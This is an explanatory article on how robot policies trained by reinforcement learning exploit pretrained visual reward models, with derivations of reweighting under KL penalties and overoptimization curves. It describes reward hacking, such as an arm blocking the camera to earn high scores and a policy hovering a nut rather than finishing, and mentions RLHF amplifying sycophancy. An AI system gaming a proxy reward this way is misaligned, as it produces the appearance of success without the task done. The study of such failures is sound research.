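# How robot policies exploit pretrained visual reward models under reinforcement learning

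## How a robot is trained on a learned visual reward

A visual reward model is a learned function that scores a robot's camera images for how far a task has advanced or whether it is complete. It usually also takes a written instruction or a picture of the goal as input. Engineers use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numbers in return, and shifts toward the actions that produced higher ones. The robots are mostly arms that open drawers, stack blocks or move things around a table. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods of this general kind, all of which use a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data so that it can be reused for other purposes.

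A visual reward model needs a camera and a sentence describing the task, so nobody has to write the reward by hand. For lifting an object, the natural hand-written reward is the object's height above the ground, but Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *RoboCLIP* that this height is hard to obtain without full knowledge of the scene. A person could instead watch and label every attempt, but that takes a great deal of labour.

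### The training loop

The state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as joint angles, the positions of drawers and cubes, and which surfaces are touching. Cameras capture only part of it. A policy is a rule, here a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. A rollout is one run of the policy from the start to the end of an episode.

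In each round of training, the policy controls the robot while cameras record. The reward model takes the frames and the instruction as input and outputs a score, either at every step or once at the end of the rollout. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the actions in high-scoring rollouts more likely, and the next round uses the updated policy.

Reinforcement learning combines the rewards from successive steps into a single total called the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the rollouts that policy would produce.

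*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) defines the problem as a search for the policy parameters φ that maximize the expected value of R_θ(o₁…o_T; c), where o₁…o_T are the images from one rollout, c is the instruction, and θ stands for the parameters of the reward model. Training changes only φ, and a reward model whose θ stays fixed is called a frozen reward. The score is computed from the images and the instruction, not from the true outcome, such as whether a drawer actually opened. It is therefore a proxy reward, and it is the only reward the optimizer receives.

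Anyone who wants to know both must therefore measure the outcome separately. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulator. A simulated arm has to open the middle one of several drawers by at least 54 mm, and success is determined from the simulator's joint readings, which the reward model never receives. Each training run takes 40 rounds of 126 episodes, or about 5,000 attempts. Training uses PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely when they turned out better than expected and limits how much each update can change the policy.

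It also helps to measure how far this training has moved the policy from its initial version, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over actions drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If a policy used to reach for each of two drawers half the time and now reaches for one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 in natural-log units. Because training moves the policy toward higher reward, researchers often use KL divergence to gauge optimization pressure.

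### Scores from distance and similarity

One way to get a score is to compare the current image with a picture of the finished task. The comparison uses an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, because a shadow can change more pixels than closing a drawer does. In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) trained such an encoder, VIP, on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday activities that contains no robot task data. They trained it so that the distance between the embeddings of a frame and the last frame of its clip reflects how many steps remain. For a new robot task, the user supplies a goal image, and the reward for each step is how much that step reduced the embedding distance to the goal. When these rewards are summed without discounting,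 the intermediate terms cancel, so the total is how much closer the last image is to the goal than the first one was.

A goal image is hard to produce for a task nobody has done yet, so it is easier to describe the goal in a sentence. CLIP, a widely used pair of encoders, was trained to place images near their own captions in a shared embedding space. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos et al., 2023) uses the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the rendered scene and a phrase such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" as the reward, with no further training of the reward model. However, CLIP's captions describe still images, while a task unfolds over time. *LIV* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) starts from CLIP's weights and continues training on 90,000 annotated clips of people working in kitchens, with an objective that combines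 caption matching with VIP's ordering of frames. The resulting model can score each frame against either a sentence or a goal image.

RoboCLIP scores each episode as a whole. It downsamples the episode's video from 128 frames to 32 and embeds it with a network pretrained on instructional videos of people. The similarity score is the dot product of this embedding and that of a text description or a single demonstration video. The robot receives this score as its reward at the last step and zero at every earlier step.

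### Labels from the clock

None of these similarities was built to mean "60% done". Progress models aim at exactly that, and they need frames with progress labels. Labelling every frame by hand is expensive, so a common source of supervision, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, is the order of frames in successful demonstrations, on the assumption that later frames lie closer to completion. The simplest version gives frame t of a successful video with T frames the label

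p_t = t/T

so that in a 200-frame video of a drawer opening, frame 50 gets 0.25 and the last frame gets 1.

The label requires no manual annotation and is roughly right on successful videos. However, training minimizes a sum of errors over only the frames in the data. If no video shows the upper drawer open and the requested middle one still shut, that scene adds no term to the sum, and the labels are equally compatible with a score of 0 or 1 for it. The range of states that the data covers is its data support, and scores outside it are extrapolations from patterns in the training videos. In successful videos, the elapsed time, the arm's movement, its contact with a handle and the sliding of a drawer all increase together, and t/T does not identify which one the score should follow. Opening the wrong drawer involves most of these changes, so it may also receive a high score.

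Adding failed videos does not fix this if they are labeled the same way, because t/T would give the last frame the maximum score even if the cup ended up on the floor. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) learns a progress reward from a small set of demonstrations and creates failures by playing parts of the videos backward, with lower targets for the reversed frames. This teaches the model that progress can fall. But Liang and colleagues argue in their survey that a real setback, such as a dropped object, unfolds forward in time, so a reversed video shows something that rarely happens to a robot.

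Tests on real failures give the objection some support. Tian and colleagues compared three reward models with human judgements of recorded robot rollouts. On picking and placing, the models ranked pairs of rollouts the same way people did 72% to 77% of the time. On tool use the figure was 52% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%. In one recording, a robot pours nuts and spills some beside the plate, but the scores from two of the models, including ReWiND, keep rising during the spill. Tian and colleagues did not train a policy against the models in this comparison, so it shows that the errors exist but not whether a policy would learn to exploit them.

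### Prompted and fine-tuned reward models

Another approach skips the labels and asks a large vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text, how complete the task looks. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, found that when the model saw the frames in order, it tended to output steadily rising percentages for every video, good or bad. Their method, GVL, therefore shuffles the frames, keeps the opening frame as an anchor, and asks for a completion percentage from 0 to 100 for each of the others. They measure how well the ranking of the scores matches the true order of the frames, and call this value-order correlation. A perfect match on a successful video gives 1, but a score that merely counts frames would also get 1, so a high value on successful videos is weak evidence about how the method scores failures.

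The newer general-purpose reward models are vision-language models fine-tuned on robot data. RoboReward (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) takes a video of a whole episode and returns a grade from 1 (no change relevant to the goal) to 5 (every requirement met). Most available robot videos show successes, so the team created failure examples by changing the instructions paired with the videos. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf" and none on cleaning the pot. The team also cut successful videos short to create examples with partial grades. The 8-billion-parameter version's grades differ from human-verified grades by 0.665 points on average, a slightly smaller error than that of the best commercial model they tested.

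*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model with three outputs. It estimates progress and the probability of success for each frame of a video, and when given two videos, it predicts which one does the task better. The progress output learns from t/T (the fraction of the video elapsed) on expert demonstrations, from falling targets on rewound videos, and from partial scores where a dataset supplies them. For a video paired with another task's instruction, the progress target is zero, so that doing the wrong task well earns no reward. The preference output lets the model learn from failed attempts without progress labels, as long as the successful attempt is clearly better. The training set contains over a million robot and human trajectories.

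These additions widen the data support, but how far depends on the mismatches they contain. An instruction borrowed from a different task usually differs from the video in several ways, whereas a robot that opens the upper drawer when told to open the middle one gets only one relation wrong.

### Where the policy starts

Rocamonde and colleagues trained their simulated humanoid from scratch. This is feasible because a simulator can run many attempts quickly. Early in training, a policy that starts from scratch reaches states that nobody has demonstrated. Training from scratch is usually too slow on physical robots, so engineers tend to start with a policy that already copies human demonstrations and succeeds some of the time, then improve it with reinforcement learning.

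Fine-tuning changes the policy's weights. Luo and colleagues fine-tune all 251.7 million parameters of a diffusion policy, a network that produces a short run of actions by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The alternative is to leave the weights alone and choose the starting noise. This works because, in the common deterministic form of the procedure, a given observation and starting noise always yield the same action. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) uses this property in a method called DSRL, which trains a second, much smaller policy to choose the noise. For this smaller policy, the frozen network is in effect part of the environment. In some of the paper's real-robot cases, success rose from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 episodes.

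DSRL can only select among actions that the frozen network produces from some noise, and nothing guarantees that these include every useful action. The restriction also keeps a robot away from behaviour that a faulty reward would favour, but only if the frozen policy cannot produce that behaviour. If the initial policy sometimes opens the wrong drawer, DSRL can still select the noise that leads it to do so.

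Many of the real-robot results with learned rewards come from DSRL. Lee and colleagues used it with RoboReward's grades to raise success at moving a toy monkey from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% when a person supplied the reward. On opening a drawer, success rose from 10% to 80% with the learned reward and to 90% with the human one. Each figure is based on 20 trials, so the gap on the toy monkey task is ten successes against fifteen, too few to tell how much worse the learned reward is. Liang and colleagues used DSRL with Robometer's scores on a different robot and raised success from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of training. Frozen visual rewards can therefore work, and not every error in them prevents a robot from learning the task.

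### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Random errors in a reward model slow training but don't misdirect it. Suppose the model's scores scatter around the right value by 0.3, regardless of what the robot does. Averaged over 100 rollouts of the same behaviour, the error shrinks to about 0.03. But if the model instead adds 0.3 whenever the gripper blocks the camera's view of the cup, that error stays at 0.3 however many rollouts are averaged. If the policy can make the gripper block the view, the optimizer will make this more frequent, as it would any other source of reward. An error of this second kind is exploitable, and exploitation is gaining score through such errors instead of by doing the task.

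The VIP experiments gave an early sign of the difference. Ma and colleagues used several image encoders as rewards for a planner, a program that tries many action sequences in a simulator and moves toward the ones that score best. When they let the planner try more sequences per step, success rose to 44% with VIP but often fell with the other encoders. Independent noise would have made the extra search less useful, but it probably would not have made the robot worse. The decline suggests that the other encoders' rewards contain errors that a stronger search is more likely to find.

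Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023), however, say they were somewhat surprised to find little sign of exploitation in the CLIP experiments in *VLM-RM*. They saw something like it in preliminary runs with smaller CLIP models but did not see it with larger ones. Yet the same humanoid could stand on one leg or cross its arms only briefly. Even with the checkpoint that had the highest CLIP score, it held neither pose for half of any rollout that a human rater judged. They attribute this to the limits of the CLIP models they used, not to the approach.

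Lee and colleagues offer a more general reason for optimism. Across three simulated tasks, reward models with smaller average error on held-out rollouts produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. But a small average error doesn't rule out exploitation, because the average weights each kind of scene by how often it occurred in the recordings, and training changes those frequencies. A failure that is rare in the test set but scores like a success barely affects the average error, yet training rewards the policy for it and can make it common. Average error therefore doesn't show how the rates of true success and each kind of failure change as training pushes the score up.

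## Why optimizing an imperfect reward changes which outcomes occur

An idealized optimizer makes these shifts in outcome rates easy to calculate. Suppose training could assign any probability at all to each possible rollout, at a charge for moving away from the initial policy. Write τ for a rollout, r(τ) for its total score, and π₀(τ) and π(τ) for its probability under the initial and the new policy. The optimizer maximizes

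E_π[r(τ)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected score under the new policy. The second is the KL divergence from the initial policy multiplied by a constant β, which sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence. A large β keeps the new policy close to the initial one. When β is small, the new policy depends almost entirely on the score.

### How the optimum reweights rollouts

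A few lines of algebra give the solution. Take the distribution

π_β(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r(τ)/β) over the initial policy's rollouts and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(τ) = β log(π_β(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(τ) in the objective cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β)

Only the second part depends on π. The divergence in it reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions match, so the best choice is π = π_β.

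The optimal policy is thus the initial policy with each rollout's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 0.5, if one rollout scores 0.2 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the initial policy as a prior belief and the exponentiated reward as evidence that updates it. The result doesn't depend on the training method. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, approximate it for language-model agents whose weights they cannot change. They run several copies of an agent in parallel, drop those heading for low reward and duplicate those heading for high reward.

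Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a progress reward given at each of 300 steps influences the policy much more than the same reward given once at the end. A training run doesn't have to set β. The PPO runs in CriticHack limit the size of each update instead, and after training, Luo and colleagues choose the β at which the reweighted rollouts gain as much score as the trained policy did. Below, β describes how far optimization has gone.

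### Weak optimization compares each outcome with the average

Now sort the rollouts into outcome classes. If class c has initial share p₀(c), adding up the reweighted probabilities gives its new share:

p_β(c) = p₀(c) · M_c / Z

where M_c is the average of exp(r/β) within the class. This holds at every β. When β is large, r/β is small and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so

p_β(c) ≈ p₀(c) · [1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β]

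with r̄_c the mean score in the class and r̄ the mean over all rollouts. Under weak optimization, then, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean reward exceeds the population mean.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives this condition for language models that learn to agree with a user's false beliefs. It also shows that the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's initial share, so a behaviour that the initial policy almost never produces barely grows at first, however well it scores.

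Under this rule, a failure becomes more common if it scores above the average rollout, even if successes score higher. A robot policy that mostly fails has a low average, so its failures can meet this condition more easily.

### A worked example with three outcomes

Luo and colleagues report that, before any reinforcement learning, their policy opened the requested middle drawer in 17.2% of 512 rollouts on the drawer task. In another 14.1%, it failed to open the middle drawer and pulled the upper drawer further open. This is a wrong-object failure, meaning that the robot performs the instructed action on an object the instruction did not name. Robometer's success score averaged 0.64 on the successes, 0.61 on the wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all rollouts. The other failures, which made up 68.7% of rollouts, must then average (0.32 − 0.172 × 0.64 − 0.141 × 0.61) / 0.687, or about 0.18.

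For simplicity, we assign every rollout the mean score of its class. At β = 0.5, the weights are then e^1.28, e^1.22 and e^0.36.

| Outcome | Initial share | Score | Weight | Share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% |

Success and wrong-object failures both grow by more than 60%, while the other failures become less common. The reward model scores success only 0.03 higher than wrong-object failures, so the ratio between the two hardly changes. If it had scored wrong-object failures at 0.18 as well, the same β would have produced 34% success and 11% wrong-object failures. The scoring error therefore lowers the success rate by a few percentage points and doubles the rate of wrong-object failures.

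The initial policy matters as much as the reward model. With the same three scores, a policy that starts with 90% success, 8% wrong-object failures and 2% other failures has a mean score of about 0.63. Wrong-object failures score below that mean, so training makes them rarer. They can also start to decline partway through a single run, because at any stage of the reweighting a class grows only while its current mean score exceeds the current population mean. In the simplified example, wrong-object failures peak at about 37% when β is near 0.11, as the rising population mean passes their score of 0.61.

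### Strong optimization depends on the highest scores

That later decline depends on the simplification. Real scores vary within a class, and as β shrinks, exp(r/β) becomes so steep that the few highest-scoring rollouts outweigh all the others, regardless of the class means.

Suppose that half the wrong-object failures score 0.95 and half score 0.27, and that the other two classes are unchanged. The scores 0.95 and 0.27 are invented, but their mean is still 0.61.

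| β | Success, one score per class | Wrong-object, one score per class | Success, split scores | Wrong-object, split scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 23% | 28% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 85% | 15% | 0% | 100% |

At β = 0.5, the two versions give similar results. At β = 0.1, success has reached 61% in one and dropped below its starting level in the other, although the class means are identical. With split scores, success first rises as optimization gets stronger, then falls because training replaces successes with failures that score even higher. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about text, where a few bad answers with very high scores can reverse the direction that the means predict.

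Robometer's scores on a second drawer layout have such a tail. Luo and colleagues pooled 20,992 rollouts from a starting policy and policies trained from it. The pool contained 6,340 successes and 3,636 wrong-object failures, yet wrong-object failures made up 13 of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts and 156 of the top 256. On this layout they also had a higher mean score than successes, 0.70 against 0.65, so weak and strong optimization both favour them. Some of the team's more heavily optimized runs reached the second regime, and their success rates fell.

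### Proxy and true reward in language models

Overoptimization occurs when proxy reward keeps rising while the true outcome stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements, using text, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed a true reward that they could query cheaply, so they replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and called its score the gold reward. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict its preferences, then optimized a language model against each proxy with either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

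The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and a and b are fitted constants. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline milder. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences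 directly, without a separate reward model.

The formulas describe the decline but don't explain it, and random error can't explain it either. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and noise are both normally distributed. Then each extra point of proxy reward raises the true reward by an average of Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)) points, which is half a point when the variances are equal. On average, the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that some other kind of error causes the decline in their curves.

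Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the true reward. If both are normally distributed, the expected true reward at a given proxy score is proportional to Var(true) + Cov(true, error). They prove that when the true reward varies more than the error, raising the proxy still raises the true reward without limit, even though the correlation between the two fades to zero. The formula also implies that if the error varies more than the true reward and is largest where the task goes worst, the sum can be negative, in which case higher proxy scores mean worse outcomes. High scores for opening the wrong drawer are errors of this type, since they occur only in rollouts that fail.

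### Heavy-tailed errors and small average errors

A KL penalty is meant to limit the damage by keeping the policy near behaviour that the reward model scores sensibly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail completely if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential. If a policy raises the probability of exceeding a very high score t to c/t, for some constant c, its mean reward rises by roughly c. As t grows, the KL divergence this change requires shrinks to zero, because such scores were already relatively likely under the heavy-tailed distribution. The policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward while behaving almost exactly as before and doing the task no better. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, relaxing the penalty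 makes the true reward grow without limit. The language reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, though they doubt that real errors are independent.

The catastrophic version doesn't occur with most visual reward models, because their scores have an upper bound. When scores lie between 0 and 1, a policy within KL divergence K of the initial one can raise its expected score by at most √(K/2), so the possible gain approaches zero as the divergence does. A raw dot product between embeddings, such as RoboCLIP's score, has no fixed upper bound. Policies can still exploit bounded scores, as in the drawer example, where every score lies between 0 and 1.

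A small average error in the reward model does not guarantee a good policy, because errors on rare failures hardly affect the average. Luo and colleagues cite a result from *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), subtitled "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". Regret is the gap in true outcome between the best available policy and the trained one. An invented example shows how much the outcome then depends on optimization pressure. A policy succeeds in 20% of rollouts. The reward model scores successes at 0.9 and ordinary failures at 0, but it gives a 1 to an odd failure that occurs once in a thousand rollouts. If a perfect model would give 1 to success and 0 to everything else, the average error is about 0.02.

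Optimizing this reward produces 99% success at β = 0.1 but 99% odd failures at β = 0.01, although its average error is the same and only the optimization pressure differs. Rare failures are harder to exploit at first, because always producing an outcome of initial probability p requires a KL divergence of at least log(1/p) from the initial policy. But that minimum is only 6.9 nats (the natural-log unit of KL) for a one-in-a-thousand failure and 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million failure.

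How far a policy can usefully be optimized against a reward model also depends on the reward model's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-reward set-up with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons between answers. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in true reward grew roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K. Once K exceeds log M, optimizing further does not increase the achievable gain. More data then helps only slowly, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the achievable gain by a factor of about 1.4.

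In their theory, only comparisons relevant to the case at hand count. If one comparison in ten thousand concerns scenes like the one in front of the robot, a million comparisons include only a hundred that count. Their experiments use only text, so the constants won't transfer to a camera-based score. The dependence on relevant data probably will, because a reward model's training data may cover many robots and kitchens but include very few cabinets with two similar drawers.

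### What carries over to robots

The theory's use of KL divergence transfers without change. The probability of a rollout is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the physical probabilities of what each action leads to. The physical probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio of rollout probabilities. The KL divergence between rollouts is therefore the expected sum of the divergences between the policies' action distributions at each step, which an engineer can compute without a model of the physics.

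The reweighting formula needs a stronger assumption. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) shows that the formula is exact when an action taken in a given state always has the same result. Text generation satisfies this, since adding a word to a sentence always yields the same longer sentence. Robot manipulation does not, because drawers can stick and cubes can slip. The formula then treats the policy as if it could choose these chance outcomes as well as its actions, so the behaviour it predicts is too optimistic and takes too much risk.

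Suppose a robot initially chooses between two moves with equal probability. A hard tug scores 1 in one attempt out of ten and 0 otherwise, while a gentle pull always scores 0.3. At β = 0.1, reweighting whole rollouts predicts hard tugs 99% of the time, because it can make lucky tugs more likely without also making unlucky ones more likely. A real policy can choose to tug but can't choose whether the tug is lucky. The best it can do is weight each move by its average score, which makes it pick the gentle pull 88% of the time. A high-scoring accident that no action reliably causes is therefore much harder to exploit than its score suggests. The rule for weak optimization still holds in a reduced form, in which only score differences caused by the actions can shift the outcomes.

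Physics also limits which outcomes the robot can reach. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The environment's dynamics determine which combinations of frequencies are possible, and these combinations form a shape with flat faces and corners. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. Moving in the proxy reward's direction also raises the true reward at first, provided the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the policy reaches a face, it can only move along it, and the movement that still raises the proxy reward may lower the true reward. In the paper's experiments, which used small simulated worlds such as grids and trees, the true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of cases. For a robot, the faces are determined by joint limits, friction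 and the shapes of the objects it handles. Even if a reward model greatly overrates a scene, the error won't affect training if the robot cannot bring that scene about.

Even when a policy can reach two outcomes, it may not be able to substitute one for the other. In CriticHack's second task, the robot has to stack a red cube on a block and leave another cube alone. The initial policy chooses a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube replaces a correct stack rather than a failed grasp. Luo and colleagues therefore compare the score of wrong-cube stacks only with that of correct stacks. The reweighting formula has the same form within any such subset of rollouts, but someone has to work out which outcomes the policy substitutes for each other. Starting scenes also limit substitution, because no policy can replace a rollout that began with the cup out of reach with one that began with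 the cup close by.

The last assumption is that training only redistributes behaviour the initial policy already shows. This is nearly true when the network stays frozen and training only selects its starting noise. When Luo and colleagues trained policies this way, with 24 fixed noise sequences to choose from, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. Full fine-tuning is less predictable. After reweighting the 512 initial drawer rollouts to match the score gain from Robometer training, they predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. Training produced increases of 10.0 and 10.2 points. On the second layout, with a task-specific success classifier as the reward, they predicted 33 points more success, but training produced 16. Much of the extra score there must have come from behaviour that the initial rollouts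 did not show.

How far the policies move also suggests this. On average, the drawer policies trained on Robometer end up with a KL divergence of 2.46 nats from the initial policy at each decision, or about 185 nats over the 75 decisions in a rollout. In the three-class example, reweighting achieves the same gain in score with less than 0.2 nats. Part of the difference arises because the measure also counts changes in intermediate denoising steps that may not affect the final action. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same result, and they warn against using KL to compare different optimizers. Even so, a policy that moves this far can arrive at motions that the initial policy almost never made, and the initial rollouts then contain no scores from which to predict those motions.

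## Reward that rises while the task is never done

When training leads a policy to motions it almost never made before, the robot also produces scenes on which the reward model has little or no data. The model has to extrapolate, and it scores some of these scenes too low and others too high. In the best-known form of exploitation, the policy learns to produce the scenes that score too high, so the reward can rise throughout training even if the robot never does the task.

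### How an unfamiliar scene becomes a common one

A robot learning to put a nut on a peg acts partly at random, so it sometimes drops the nut, knocks it off the table or holds it up in front of the camera. If one of these scenes should score 0.2 but the reward model outputs 0.8, the optimizer makes the actions that led there more likely, as it would after a success. The next batch of rollouts contains more scenes of this kind, with small variations, and the optimizer reinforces the variations that score higher still. After enough rounds, most episodes end in a scene that the robot first reached by accident.

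When the reward model scores a scene too low, the policy moves away from that scene and the error stops mattering, unless the scene is the finished task.

This can happen even when the reward model doesn't overrate failures on average, because training searches for the highest score. Suppose that failures should score 0.2, that successes score 0.8, and that the errors on unfamiliar kinds of failure are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. If the robot encounters ten kinds of failure, the highest-scoring one will get about 0.5 on average. If it encounters a thousand, the highest-scoring one will get about 0.85, more than a success scores. If the reward model is frozen, such an error persists throughout training.

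### Success classifiers and reward delusions

Roboticists ran into this problem before anyone used large vision-language models as rewards. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes it for success classifiers, networks that learn from example images to output the probability p that a task is complete. The robot's reward is log p, which is 0 when p is 1 and falls as p falls. A user can easily photograph a mug on a coaster, but can't easily photograph every way the mug could be off it. Singh and colleagues argue that a policy will therefore reach states unlike the training images, and that the classifier will wrongly label some of those states as successes. In their view, only negative examples from the entire state space would rule this out.

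One experiment used such a classifier to train a physical robot arm on three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book on a shelf. The robot had 80 images of success for each task. With a classifier trained once in advance, it failed all ten trials of every task. The cloth task was learnable, because the same robot succeeded in all ten trials with each of three methods that kept adding its own states to the classifier's training data.

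These zero success rates suggest exploitation but don't prove it. Singh and colleagues report how often the robot succeeded, but not what the classifier output. A policy that collects false positives and one that gets no useful signal would both score zero. Some of the simulated tasks were also hard to learn from any yes-or-no reward. Most runs failed at opening a cabinet door even with a true success signal.

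Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, give more direct evidence of the error, which they call a "reward delusion". They worked in simulation with a two-legged walker and an arm that lifts a toy banana or stacks cubes. They trained their reward models on camera images labelled with the true reward. The images came from every stage of another policy's training, from random movement to expert performance, so they included many failures. On the lifting task, they compared the predicted reward with the true one and found that the plain reward model overestimated what its policy had achieved.

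On the stacking task, the arm learned to block the camera's view of every object, and the reward model gave this a high score. The policy had no access to the images. Xu and Denil gave it a short list of numbers describing the physical state, so that they could study the reward model separately from the difficulty of learning from pixels. The policy learned to block the camera only because the reward went up when the arm was in certain positions.

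### The Assemble-Nut experiment

Those reward models were small, single-task networks. A general-purpose vision-language model is trained on far broader data, so it might recognize an unfinished task even in a scene it has no specific examples of. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) tested this by using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, without fine-tuning, as a success detector. A success detector is a model or person that gives a yes-or-no judgement of whether a task is complete.

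The task, Assemble-Nut from the simulated MetaWorld benchmark, was to pick up a nut and place it onto a peg. At every step, the vision-language model received images from the episode so far and output 1 for complete or 0 for incomplete. The robot had a good start because the training method runs two policies, one that imitates demonstrations and one that learns from the reward. At each step, the robot takes whichever of their proposed actions has the higher estimated return.

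Over five training runs, the robot's reward rose to a high level, but the simulator, which tracks the nut's position, never recorded a success.

The vision-language model's output on successful demonstrations explains much of this. Gumbsch and colleagues cut three demonstrations of each task into clips. Every clip starts at the beginning of the demonstration and stops at a different frame, so some clips end before the task is complete and others end after. The table gives the share of each kind that the model marked as successful under the original instruction.

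| Task | Unfinished clips marked successful | Finished clips marked successful |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% | 0.6% |
| Can into a container | 26.1% | 100% |
| Square nut onto a peg | 1.4% | 33.3% |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0% | 0% |

On Assemble-Nut, the reward model's false-positive rate was only 5.3%, but an unfinished clip was still almost nine times as likely to earn a reward as a finished one. The model often output 1 while the gripper was still lifting the nut, then 0 once the nut was on the peg. Because the finished task scores below average, even weak optimization pushes the policy away from finishing. Better exploration would not have helped, because a robot that happened to put the nut on the peg would usually have earned less from then on than by holding the nut in the air.

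The overrated scenes in Assemble-Nut occur in every successful demonstration. The robot passes through them on the way to the peg and only has to stop there, whereas the arm that hid the cubes in the cube-stacking case had to find a scene that nobody demonstrates. Simulated nuts and pegs may well be rare in the vision-language model's training data, so its scores may still be extrapolations, but the scenes are ordinary for the policy.

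To show the effect more clearly, Gumbsch and colleagues also queried the model at every step in this experiment, which makes false positives especially rewarding. A robot that holds the nut in an overrated position for 50 steps can collect 50 rewards, while a single judgement at the end of the episode could give it at most one. All their other experiments used a single final judgement, partly because querying a large model at every step costs too much. The same success detector still did badly in most of them, but not always as badly as in this one.

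The damage was smaller still on a physical arm that had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes, policies trained on a corrected instruction had a success rate 20% higher than those trained on the original, averaged over three runs. So policies trained on the original instruction did still learn something. No physical-robot result here is as clear-cut as the simulated one, where the reward and the true outcome were both recorded and diverged.

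### Why false positives do more harm than missed successes

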